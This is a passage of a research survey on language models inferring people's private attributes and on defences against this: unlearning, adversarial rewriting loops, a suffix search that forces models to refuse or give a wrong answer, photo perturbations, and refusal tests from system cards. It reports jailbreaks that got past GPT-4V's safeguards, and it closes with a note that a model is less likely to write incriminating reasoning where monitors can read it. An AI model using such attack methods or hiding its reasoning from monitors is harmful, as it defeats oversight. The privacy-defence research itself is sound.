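Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that many methods obscure a fact by adding false ones, without removing it. One such method trained a model on invented details about Wilhelm Wattenbach, a historian born in Rantzau, Germany. When asked where Rantzau is, the model then said it was in New York State.

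Their alternative, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model until it finds all the options equally likely. For a question with *C* options, it minimises

Σ *p*(*c*) log(*p*(*c*) / (1/*C*)),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of option *c*. If the model gives the right one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, the sum is 1.22. If it gives each 25%, the sum is zero. A matching term keeps the answers about other people as they were. In tests on ten people with Wikipedia entries, the model came to say that it had no information in response to 92.7% of open questions, although the training had never shown it a refusal. NPO badly damaged what the same model could say about everyone else.

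Spreading probability evenly across the answers is sounder than making the right answer as unlikely as possible, because it leaves no conspicuously low probability for an auditor to find. This advantage remains theoretical because Hu and colleagues didn't include DF-MCQ in their audit.

In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) focus on the sensitive parts of an answer. Their method breaks the answer into single facts and finds the smallest set whose removal stops the disclosure. It then writes a new answer without those facts and trains the model to prefer it. On questions about fictitious authors, the method scored 0.89 out of 1 for forgetting and 0.92 for keeping other knowledge. Training the model to prefer stock safe replies instead scored 0.70 for keeping other knowledge.

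Cong, Song and colleagues use a policy that treats as sensitive any sensitive attribute that appears in the answer but not in the question. Read literally, the policy would cover the Bradford inference, since "Muslim" appears nowhere in the post. But they applied it to facts that the models had memorised. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way would withhold an attribute it had inferred from a stranger's post.

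*Beyond Output Suppression* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of faces alongside invented names, addresses and phone numbers. The researchers trained models to withhold these details, but the models still revealed them when the researchers constrained the form of the reply, because the training had barely changed how most layers represented the picture. Their method, VIPE, instead trains a model to represent each picture almost as if the details were masked. Models trained this way leaked far less under the same test and stayed competitive on general tasks.

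VIPE needs a masked copy of every picture, which is easy to make when the private information is a phone number in one corner. A copy of the Bradford post with no trace of religion would have to omit the fast, the Friday absences and the city. A model that treated the original and the copy alike would miss the author's complaint.

DF-MCQ could be adapted more directly by training a model on questions about the religion of authors it has never encountered. The target would have to be each religion's share of the population, because an even spread over four options would put the chance that any author is Muslim at 25% in a country where the true share is 6%. Testers would then need new posts with unfamiliar clues to see whether the effect carried over. They would also need ordinary requests, such as the one for a restaurant, to see whether the model still used the religion it no longer named.

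## Experiments on altering text and images before a model reads them

Only someone who controls a model can make it unlearn anything. The author in Bradford doesn't control the models that strangers may run on the post, but can change the post before publishing it. A company can likewise change its customers' messages before sharing them. Once a clue is removed from the text, nobody can use it, whatever model they run and whether or not they have its weights.

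### Removing names and explicit statements

The usual method is to mask names, places, dates and contact details. A masking tool would probably mask "Bradford" but leave the mention of the fast. Using the made-up figures from earlier, the probability that the author is Muslim would fall only from 99% to 93%, or to 72% if the tool also masked the Friday absences.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested a related method on complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B flagged messages in which users described themselves, for example as a single mother. It flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection. The researchers removed the flagged messages and asked the same model to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from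 the rest.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Simpler classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The scores are weighted F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores weighted by group size. A group's F1 combines the share of its members that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's assignments to that group that are correct.

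The score for country is high partly because the filter left many clues in the messages. The paper's introduction describes removing names and places as well, but according to its methods section, name detection was used only for a separate audit. The remaining messages could therefore still mention a local bank or a price in rupees, and many Brazilians revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The gender result is less impressive than it looks, because it works out to about 76% accuracy, and answering "male" every time would be right for 66% of these users. The model made a little over a quarter fewer errors than that.

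Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The model correctly identified only half of the women, often because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or knew about software. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. The filter may have made such mistakes more common, since it removed statements that would have corrected them.

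Zaman and Garimella also tested whether the model could infer the religion of 212 of the Indian users, and it scored 0.71 on the filtered chats. That may be no better than guessing, because answering "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71 if 80% of the group were Hindu, roughly the national share.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

A masking tool looks for types of word, while a language model looks for anything that gives the writer away. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used this ability for defence. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, works as a loop:

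1. One model acts as the attacker. It reads the text, guesses each attribute and explains which details led to the guess.
2. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, receives the text and the explanation. It removes those details or makes them vaguer.
3. The attacker reads the new version without seeing the old one. The loop ends when the attacker can no longer guess, or after a fixed number of rounds.

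One of their synthetic examples is a comment set in 2014, in which a 45-year-old jokes about the fashions of their schooldays.

| Version | Clues still in the text | Attacker's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Teased bangs, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads, Madonna, "late 80s", Spice Girls | 43, 44, 45 |
| After round 1 | Big hair, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads, Spice Girls | 38, 40, 42 |
| After round 2 | Neon windbreakers, shoulder pads | 42, 45, 48 |
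| After round 3 | "Certain fashion choices" | 28, 32, 35 |

Round 2 removed two clues but left the shoulder pads, which are enough to suggest the 1980s, and the guesses moved back towards the right age. Round 3 finally misled the attacker but lost the joke, with the writer now remembering "a certain style because that was the trend". Microsoft's Azure masking tool hid the decade and the singer but left the shoulder pads, and the attacker guessed ages of 41, 43 and 45.

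Staab and colleagues tested the loop of attacker feedback and rewriting on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original texts and 66.3% after Azure's masking. When GPT-4 also did the rewriting, its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the attacker's feedback, its accuracy after five rounds was about 10 points higher.

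Fifty people rated a sample of the results and considered 93% of the loop's rewrites usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of Azure's. But the loop's average rating for preserving meaning fell from 0.79 out of 1 after the first round to 0.67 after the third.

The loop removed precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could identify 1.3% of the cities but 46.1% of the countries. Part of the remaining accuracy is guesswork, since random guesses about sex alone would keep the overall figure well above zero. Some of GPT-4's correct answers came with a statement that it had no direct evidence, such as when it guessed that someone who wrote about lipstick was a woman.

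### Better rewriters

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, a version of the loop with two added hints. One is a list of the words a small open model attends to most when it considers the attribute. The other is a chain of steps that links the attacker's guess to particular phrases. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the attacker, still guessed correctly.

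| Texts and rewriting model | No defence | Original loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments, GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 39.1% | 28.4% |
| Synthetic comments, GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Simulated Reddit threads, GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Real Reddit comments, GPT-4o | 78.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |

On the synthetic comments, the hints helped the weaker rewriter considerably but did not help GPT-4o. They did help GPT-4o on the other two collections. However, every percentage published for the real comments is a multiple of 1/70, which suggests that the test had only about 70 items.

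An AI judge scored the rewrites for meaning, readability and invented content. Yan and colleagues report that TRACE with GPT-4o scored 86.65 out of 100, close to the original loop's 88.29. With GPT-3.5, TRACE scored 80.83 and the original loop 91.66, so the extra privacy came with a clear loss of quality on the weaker model.

They also broke the results down by attribute, with Llama-2-13B as the attacker. Its accuracy fell from 73.6% to 6.9% on location, and from 79.2% to 52.8% on gender. The gender result looks like a success, because 52.8% corresponds to 28 correct answers out of 53, and tossing a coin would get about 26 or 27 if the two genders were equally common. Yan and colleagues instead take it as a sign that rewriting can't fully protect attributes with few possible values.

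A rewrite that hides a person's true attribute can still lead the attacker to infer a false one. In one example, a James Bond fan called himself a "bloke" in Montreal, and after TRACE edited the comment, the attacker answered "Female".

Rewriting with a commercial model also requires sending the private text to its provider. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model for *GRASP* that can run on the user's own device. During training, the model writes eight versions of each text, and a frozen copy of it infers the attributes from each version and rates the version's quality. The training favours the versions with the best combined score. They compared the model with other methods on 500 difficult synthetic texts. A newer model, GLM-5, served as the attacker and also rated how much of the meaning survived.

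| Rewriter | Attacker's accuracy | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure masking | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5% | 0.72 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 33.2% | 0.36 |

The text lost some meaning with every gain in privacy, and the most private version lost almost two thirds of it. The attacker still guessed age correctly from that version 53% of the time. Some texts are very hard to anonymize because the clue is the whole point of the sentence. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives the example "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". Azure masked nothing in it, and several rounds of rewriting by language models failed to hide the attribute.

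All these experiments covered the same kinds of attributes as the original Reddit study, such as age, location and income. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh note that their model would need new training data to protect health or political views. A rewriter could probably remove the name of a medicine as easily as the name of a city, but the published scores don't measure this.

### People's own rewrites

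Most people who post online don't use any of these tools. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) asked 240 adults in the United States to hide personal attributes in text themselves. Each participant read four short synthetic texts and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer. The researchers then revealed the right answer and asked the participant to rewrite the text to hide that attribute.

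Participants spotted the revealing attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Their rewrites stopped the inference in 28% of cases. ChatGPT's rewrites, made with one simple instruction and no feedback from an attacker, stopped it in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, stopped it in 24% of cases with placeholders and 12% with vaguer words, counting only the texts in which it found something to change.

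Participants mostly reworded clues instead of removing them. One text came from a taxi driver who felt that people respected "me driving them around". A participant changed this to giving them rides, which points to the same job, while ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. A participant did better than ChatGPT on a text about the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT only changed the building to "a famous palace", while the participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot", made the monarch a man and removed the description of the halls as ornate.

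In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of those that used paraphrasing worked, compared with 63% of those that left something out, 67% of those that used a more general term and 71% of those that added ambiguity. The researchers chose the sample to contain similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies. All four rates are higher than the participants' overall success rate.

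The 28% may overstate how well people protect themselves in practice, because the researchers told participants what to hide. But the texts were not the participants' own, and someone with a real secret might try harder, though this would help only if they knew which details reveal it.

### A suffix that makes the model refuse

Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the text alone and adding a string of characters that makes the attacker's model decline to answer. Developers can train a model to refuse, but this refusal travels with the text. The method, RPS, finds the string by trial and error:

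1. Start with a short handwritten suffix, add it to the post and ask the model for the author's attribute.
2. Replace a few pieces of the suffix at random. Keep the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "I".
3. Once the probability of "I" reaches 80%, continue in the same way until the next word is a refusal word, such as "cannot" or "apologize", with a probability of at least 55%.

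In the last step, the search tries to increase

*J* = log P("I") + 5 log P(refusal word after "I").

The search can take up to 10,000 attempts, and each requires the exact probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. Yan and colleagues therefore used it on open models and report no RPS results for GPT-4o or Gemini. RPS worked very well on the synthetic comments.

| Attacker's model | No defence | Suffix only | Suffix, attacker guesses after a refusal |
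|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.7% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.2% | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1% | 0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 49.7% | 6.5% | 17.6% |

The last column is the fairer comparison with rewriting, because an attacker who gets no answer can still guess at random. The text stayed about 98% similar to the original because the method changes none of the user's words.

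The suffix leaves all the clues in place for a human reader or a model that ignores it. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, tended to give an answer even after an initial refusal. For such models, the researchers searched for a suffix that produces a particular wrong answer instead of a refusal, such as "Male" for a woman. This reduced Qwen's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3% by deliberately creating false records.

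The models may also refuse less reliably than the table suggests. In these tests they always chose the most probable next word, but many chatbots pick words at random according to their probabilities. At the thresholds where the search may stop, the full refusal opening has a probability of 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, so such a chatbot could start its reply differently up to 56% of the time, and an attacker can ask more than once.

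One suffix can work against several closely related models. A suffix that the researchers fitted to three Llama models at once cut the accuracy of a fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, from 54.1% to zero. This could help someone who doesn't know which Llama model an attacker will use, but it doesn't show whether the suffix would work against closed models from other companies.

### The same idea for photographs

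In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to pictures. A digital photo stores each colour as a value from 0 to 255, and their method can shift each value by up to 6. It calculates which shifts make a model more likely to answer "Unknown" to questions about private attributes, while trying to preserve the model's ability to answer ordinary questions about the picture, which a photo site might need for tagging or search.

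They tested it on 522 everyday photos and three open models that process images and text.

| Model | Private questions answered, before and after | Ordinary questions answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5%, 23.6% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6%, 13.6% | 97.0%, 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1%, 24.8% | 93.4%, 88.6% |

Unlike the experiments on text, this one included health. In photos that showed people, a model answered 18.8% of health questions, down from 90.1%. Questions about occupation were harder to block. The model still answered about 32% of them, possibly because uniforms and workplaces are distinctive.

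These figures measure how often the models answered, not how often they were right. The photos come from a public collection that doesn't include the subjects' real attributes, so a model that often guesses scores as a greater threat than one that rarely answers but is always correct. The protection was also weaker on private questions that hadn't been used in altering the photos. InstructBLIP answered 31.6% of these and Otter 36.0%.

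The most serious limit is that the altered photos barely worked on models other than the one they were made for. Fan and colleagues found that the effect carried over slightly between BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs, and little between other models. The method needs access to a model's internals to calculate the shifts, but a person who uploads a photo can't know which model someone will run on it.

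### How long the protection lasts

An attacker can delete the suffix. Yan and colleagues tested a crude attack that cut between 8 and 64 characters from the end of the text, and another that used GPT-4o to remove anything that looked odd. Cutting raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4%, and cleaning with GPT-4o raised Llama-3.1-8B's from zero to 33.9%. They describe the defence as robust because accuracy stayed well below the undefended level. But an attacker who removes exactly the suffix recovers the original post, so the model's accuracy returns to that level.

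Rewriting lasts better, because an attacker can't restore a detail that the writer never published. But the loop stops when today's attacker can no longer guess, and the post may stay online for decades. Anyone can later try a better model on the details that remain. Even at the time, GPT-4 underestimated what other attackers could infer from its rewrites, by about 4 percentage points after five rounds.

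When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised their rewriter only for correct guesses, it learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead the model that was attacking it in training. GLM-5, a stronger attacker, could still interpret many of the disguised clues. It was right 43.0% of the time on the difficult texts, compared with 37.7% when the training penalised every confident guess. Deleting a clue therefore gives more lasting protection than disguising it.

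A newer attacking model does not always recover much more than an older one. On texts that GPT-4o had rewritten with TRACE, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.8% on the synthetic comments and 34.7% on the simulated threads, about the same as GPT-4o's 26.7% and 33.9%. But both models are now old. A better test would give texts that seemed safe in 2024 to the best models of late 2026, and none of these studies did that.

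Recent work on a related problem suggests that such a test could go badly for some writers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The study tested identification rather than attribute inference, but a name or username can lead an attacker to the person's other posts, including any that state their religion.

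Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite the text helped only partially, and that accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as models improved. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them. People who have published little are much safer for now. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar.

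## Tests of refusals and filters in released products

Few people rewrite their posts before publishing them, so when a stranger pastes the Bradford post into a commercial chatbot, the author's main protection is whatever safeguards the provider has built in, usually refusal training and an output filter.

### How refusals and filters work

To train refusals, a developer collects requests such as "What religion is the author of this post?", decides how the model should reply to each, and trains it until those replies become likely. A model that used to begin its answer with "The author is probably" might now almost always begin with "I can't". The suffixes that Yan and colleagues attached to posts influence the same choice of opening words without any training. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to work through the written policy before they answer, as OpenAI (2025) explains in the system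 card for o3 and o4-mini, the document that describes those models' tests and safeguards.

Refusal training does little to stop the model from linking the fast to Ramadan, because the model still needs that link to answer other questions about the post. A probe could probably still read the author's religion from the model's representations, and the model could still suggest halal restaurants for the farewell dinner. Someone with the model's weights can also fine-tune it to stop refusing.

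An output filter typically scores each reply for every forbidden category and blocks it if a score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad replies but blocks more harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results for a filter against a different risk, the model imitating someone's voice. The filter checks the model's voice as it speaks and stops it if the voice isn't one of a few approved ones. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct.

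That filter compares against a fixed set of voices. Inferences about religion would be much harder to filter, because the word "Muslim" is harmless in an answer about Bradford's history, while a list of halal restaurants can reveal a person's religion without using the word.

### OpenAI's voice tests

GPT-4o processes sound directly instead of working from a transcript, so its answers can depend on how someone speaks as well as on what they say. OpenAI sorted questions about speakers into two groups:

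- **Ungrounded inference** means concluding something that the audio alone could not establish. OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, religious beliefs, politics, intelligence, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these requests.
- **Sensitive trait attribution** means concluding something that a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to answer these requests cautiously, for example by replying that the speaker sounds British.

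A separate test asked the model to identify speakers. It was supposed to refuse to name anyone from their voice, even a celebrity, but to answer when the words were enough to identify someone. For example, if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", the model should answer Abraham Lincoln.

| Share of requests handled as intended | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring traits (refusing or hedging) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
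| Identifying speakers, when it should refuse | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifying speakers, when it should answer | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The score for traits is hard to interpret because it combines how often the model refuses when it should with how often it answers when it should. Suppose half of the requests called for a refusal. A model that refused everything would score 0.50. A score of 0.84 could come from a model that always refused when it should but answered only 68% of the questions about accents, or from one that answered every question about accents but guessed at religion or race in 32% of the cases where it should have refused. The second model would be much worse for privacy, and OpenAI didn't publish the two rates separately.

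The speaker test scores the requests a model should refuse separately from those it should answer. Training improved both scores, so greater caution with the first kind of request did not require less help with the second. But the released model still failed on 17% of the requests it should have answered and 2% of those it should have refused. At those rates, if 900 of every 1,000 requests were about famous quotations and 100 asked it to name a stranger, it would mishandle 153 quotations and name two strangers. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may wrongly refuse to identify the speaker of a famous quotation.

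Refusing to name a speaker also doesn't stop a model from inferring the speaker's attributes. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats identity leakage and attribute inference as separate risks, and adds a third risk, to people talking in the background. These people may not know that an assistant is listening, so the speaker's consent doesn't cover them.

A bigger gap is that OpenAI's policy targets conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The Bradford post supports the answer "Muslim" rather well, so a model could give that answer without breaking a rule against ungrounded inference. As models get better at reading clues, such a rule will cover less of what people might want to keep private.

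### What later system cards report

OpenAI used the same idea for pictures. Its tests for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 included questions such as "what job does she have?" about a photo of a woman, which usually can't be answered from the picture alone. The table shows how often each model refused as intended, with the older model o1 for comparison.

| Request | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
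| Ungrounded inference, ordinary wording | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial wording | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Naming a person, ordinary wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naming a person, adversarial wording | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

An ordinary user would rarely get an answer out of o3, but a determined user could do better by trying repeatedly. If each adversarial attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 57% of the time. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 88%. These are rough estimates because real attempts aren't independent. A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing to discuss anyone in a photo, and OpenAI did not publish a matching score for questions about people that the models should have answered.

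These seem to be the last scores that OpenAI published for ungrounded inference. The image section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a different test, of forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. OpenAI used that test again for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Neither card's image section mentions ungrounded inference.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) reports that testers tried to make the new voice models identify speakers and sensitive traits. It gives no score for either, so outsiders can't tell whether the models have improved on GPT-4o's 0.84 for sensitive traits. It does report that the main model handled 96% of difficult requests about "personal data" safely, but it doesn't break down that broad category. The product also has more filters than GPT-4o had. They check both sides of a conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt a reply,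 play a spoken warning or end the call.

Current models are better overall at resisting manipulation than earlier ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to talk out of its refusals than its predecessor, but it tested this with a fixed set of attacks covering biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. The improvement may well extend to refusals to infer personal attributes, but nobody outside the company can check that from the published scores.

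### Outside tests with photographs and voices

Independent researchers have found larger gaps. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected ordinary pictures from Reddit, most of which show rooms and belongings instead of people. In one example, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image model, inferred from a picture of a dormitory room with a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall that the occupant was probably from Wisconsin. The researchers labelled what they could infer from each picture, 554 facts in all, and dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted.

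| GPT-4V's response | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 54.5% | 20.6% |
| After its safeguards failed | 0% | 77.6% |

When asked plainly, GPT-4V was right in fewer than half of the cases it didn't refuse, so its safeguards seem to have made its other answers less useful too. The model could do better, since once the safeguards failed it was right about the poster's sex 94.5% of the time, where they lived 87.0% and their income 46.3%. As in the study of Reddit comments, the researchers could label only what a careful person could infer, so these figures don't apply to a random photo.

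Better refusals from OpenAI would not have fully protected these posters, because others could have used an open-weight model instead. The best one in the study, CogAgent-VQA, scored 66.4%, and the researchers describe it as mostly free of safeguards. Processing the whole collection with GPT-4V cost $12 and took five minutes, compared with about 40 hours of human work. The study left out race and mental health for ethical reasons, so it can't show whether GPT-4V has stronger safeguards for those attributes.

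*HearSay Benchmark* (2026), a newer test of 13 audio models on eight attributes, found that refusals vary greatly by attribute. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of questions about a speaker's income but fewer than 2% of those about gender, and it got gender right 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced the recordings with transcripts, accuracy fell below random guessing, so the clues were in the voices. With recordings, accuracy was better than chance for most attributes, so the distinction between what audio can and can't establish is less clear than OpenAI's two groups suggest.

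An audio model can reveal more personal information when combined with a language model. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) found that such combinations inferred more sensitive attributes from recordings than the methods they were compared with. Defences applied to the model or to the recording reduced these inferences, but attackers can avoid those applied to the model by using their own.

### Guesses about people who gave nothing away

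A post about fasting contains real evidence. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested what models do when there is almost none. They took 212 questions with no obvious sign of who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and told 18 models to infer each asker's gender, race, economic status, location and education. The right response was to say that the question doesn't reveal this. For each attribute, the score was

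response rate = questions for which the model named a value / all questions.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed the attribute nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Model size didn't explain the differences, since some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed level of education for over 95% of the questions, so it may have been trained to abstain only on the best-known sensitive attributes.

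Most models guessed that the asker was an educated, well-off White man living in a city. One answer about the cruise inferred from the question's topic that the asker was White, on the grounds that White people go on more cruises.

Because the researchers told the models to guess, the response rates measure how easily an instruction produces a confident profile of someone who revealed nothing about themselves, not how often a chatbot profiles its users unprompted. OpenAI's results on BBQ, a standard test of bias, fit this pattern. When the text didn't settle a question about people, o3 correctly said so 94% of the time, but when it did choose someone, three out of four choices matched a stereotype.

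Panda and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Guesses about race and gender almost disappeared. Guesses about education persisted most, and Claude 3.5 Haiku still guessed more than the other models. An instruction like this is easy to add and requires no training, and current models are much better at giving a provider's instructions priority over a user's. GPT-6 Astra did so 99.99% of the time in OpenAI's tests. But the instruction protects people only from users who can't change it. A company that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions and can ask for a profile instead.

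### Rules against using an attribute

Some companies let their systems infer sensitive attributes but restrict what the systems may do with those inferences. The experiment that removed biased features from Gemma, a language model, had a similar aim. The best-tested example is in advertising.

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of customers and reach other users who resembled them. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to offer a modified version for housing, job and credit advertisements. The modified version, Special Ad Audiences, didn't use inputs such as age and gender. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) gave both tools the same lists and compared the resulting audiences. When a list was skewed towards one gender or age group, Special Ad Audiences produced an audience about as skewed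 as Lookalike Audiences did.

Experiments on recommender systems suggest that matching people by their activity can reproduce a gender skew even when the data has no gender column. Barring an attribute as an input therefore doesn't stop outcomes from depending on it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to retire the tool in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. It introduced a replacement, the Variance Reduction System, for housing advertisements in January 2023. The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone the advertiser was trying to reach. If women make up half of the intended audience but only 35% of those who have seen the advertisement, the system adjusts how it competes for later viewers until the gap narrows. The system does the same for race, but Meta doesn't have its American users' race on record, so the system has to estimate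 it from surnames and neighbourhoods, with added noise to protect individuals.

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, starting that December. It said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose advertisements. This list closely resembles the one in Article 9 of the GDPR.

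To apply the exclusion, the company's software must first detect that a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as health. The exclusion is also based on topic, and many clues to an attribute appear in conversations about other subjects. A request for filling meals to eat before dawn could be classed as cooking, and advertisements chosen on that basis might still correlate with the user's religion. An audit like the one of Special Ad Audiences could measure this by comparing the advertisements shown to people of different religions who never mention religion to the assistant.

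Providers also forbid some inferences by contract. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from using its services to profile people or infer their sensitive attributes. OpenAI can close an account for breaking this rule, but only if it notices the misuse. The policy also doesn't bind someone who has downloaded another company's model.

### Requests that deserve an answer

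A user might write, "I'm thirsty all the time, I get up four times a night to pee and I've lost weight. What could it be?" A useful answer mentions diabetes and urges the person to get a blood test soon. That answer infers a health condition the message doesn't state, so a model trained never to make such inferences couldn't help this person. But if the user is describing a colleague, the same answer discloses a suspicion about somebody else's health. The model can't tell the two cases apart, so if it refused in order to protect the colleague, it would also refuse people asking about their own symptoms.

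OpenAI has moved away from simple refusals, partly because they work badly when a request could be harmless or harmful. Since GPT-5, it has trained its models to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as its policy allows, instead of only deciding whether to answer. Asked about the colleague, a model might explain what causes constant thirst without saying that she has diabetes, though the user could still infer it.

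Stricter refusals can block many harmless requests for a small gain in safety. When OpenAI tested safeguards on requests for images, replacing GPT-4o's refusals with o3's raised the share of safe outcomes from 0.96 to 0.98 but cut the share of harmless requests that went through from 0.86 to 0.55. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones, so this loss isn't inevitable. As with resistance to manipulation, OpenAI did not report this separately for questions about personal attributes.

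Some safeguards require the model to infer a user's age or mental health, and a provider that blocked these inferences would lose those safeguards. Astra applies stricter rules on topics such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. OpenAI also tests whether the model can recognise a risk of self-harm from a whole conversation when no single message reveals it.

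### Use that no filter sees

A refusal or a filter can act only on what the model writes. Panda and colleagues looked for subtler effects of a model's guess about the user's gender. They had three models answer each question three times: once as asked, once for a man and once for a woman. The plain answer tended to be closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The differences were small. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female version. The differences might also come from the topic, if most writing about it addresses one gender, rather than from any view the model had formed of the particular user. Either way, the answers would contain nothing for an output filter to block.

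OpenAI's own test for this kind of use changes only the user's name, for example from Brian to Ashley, and has GPT-4o judge whether the replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. On more than 600 deliberately difficult prompts, o3's bias score was about 0.06, which OpenAI divides by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI no longer reports scores for ungrounded inference, but it still includes this test in the card for GPT-5.5. The test covers only gender, which is easy to infer from a name like Ashley.

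Telling a model to ignore an attribute is an unreliable remedy. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had users state one of 18 identities, such as "Muslim", "unemployed" or "woman", before asking questions to which the identity was irrelevant. Llama 3.3 70B's scores on one test of factual accuracy differed by up to 3.8 points between identities, although probes showed that it distinguished true answers from false ones equally well for all of them. On three open-weight models, the researchers then tried either telling the model not to use the user's identity or deleting the identity from the question whenever it didn't matter to the answer.

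| What the test measures | Change in variation with an instruction | Change with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | −11% | −77% |
| General knowledge | −73% | −89% |
| Handling ambiguous questions | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

Nearly all of the 73% came from one model, gpt-oss-20B, and the other two models hardly improved on that test. Deletion worked much better, but it depends on finding an explicit statement such as "I am Muslim", and the Bradford post doesn't contain one.

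A monitor could instead read the model's reasoning, where it might find a line such as "the user is fasting, so suggest somewhere halal". OpenAI found with GPT-5 that monitors detected considerably more misbehaviour when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. But GPT-6 Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning shows and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Those tests concerned misbehaviour such as sabotage, not guesses about users. A model may not need to write any reasoning to make an inference as easy as the one about the Bradford author.
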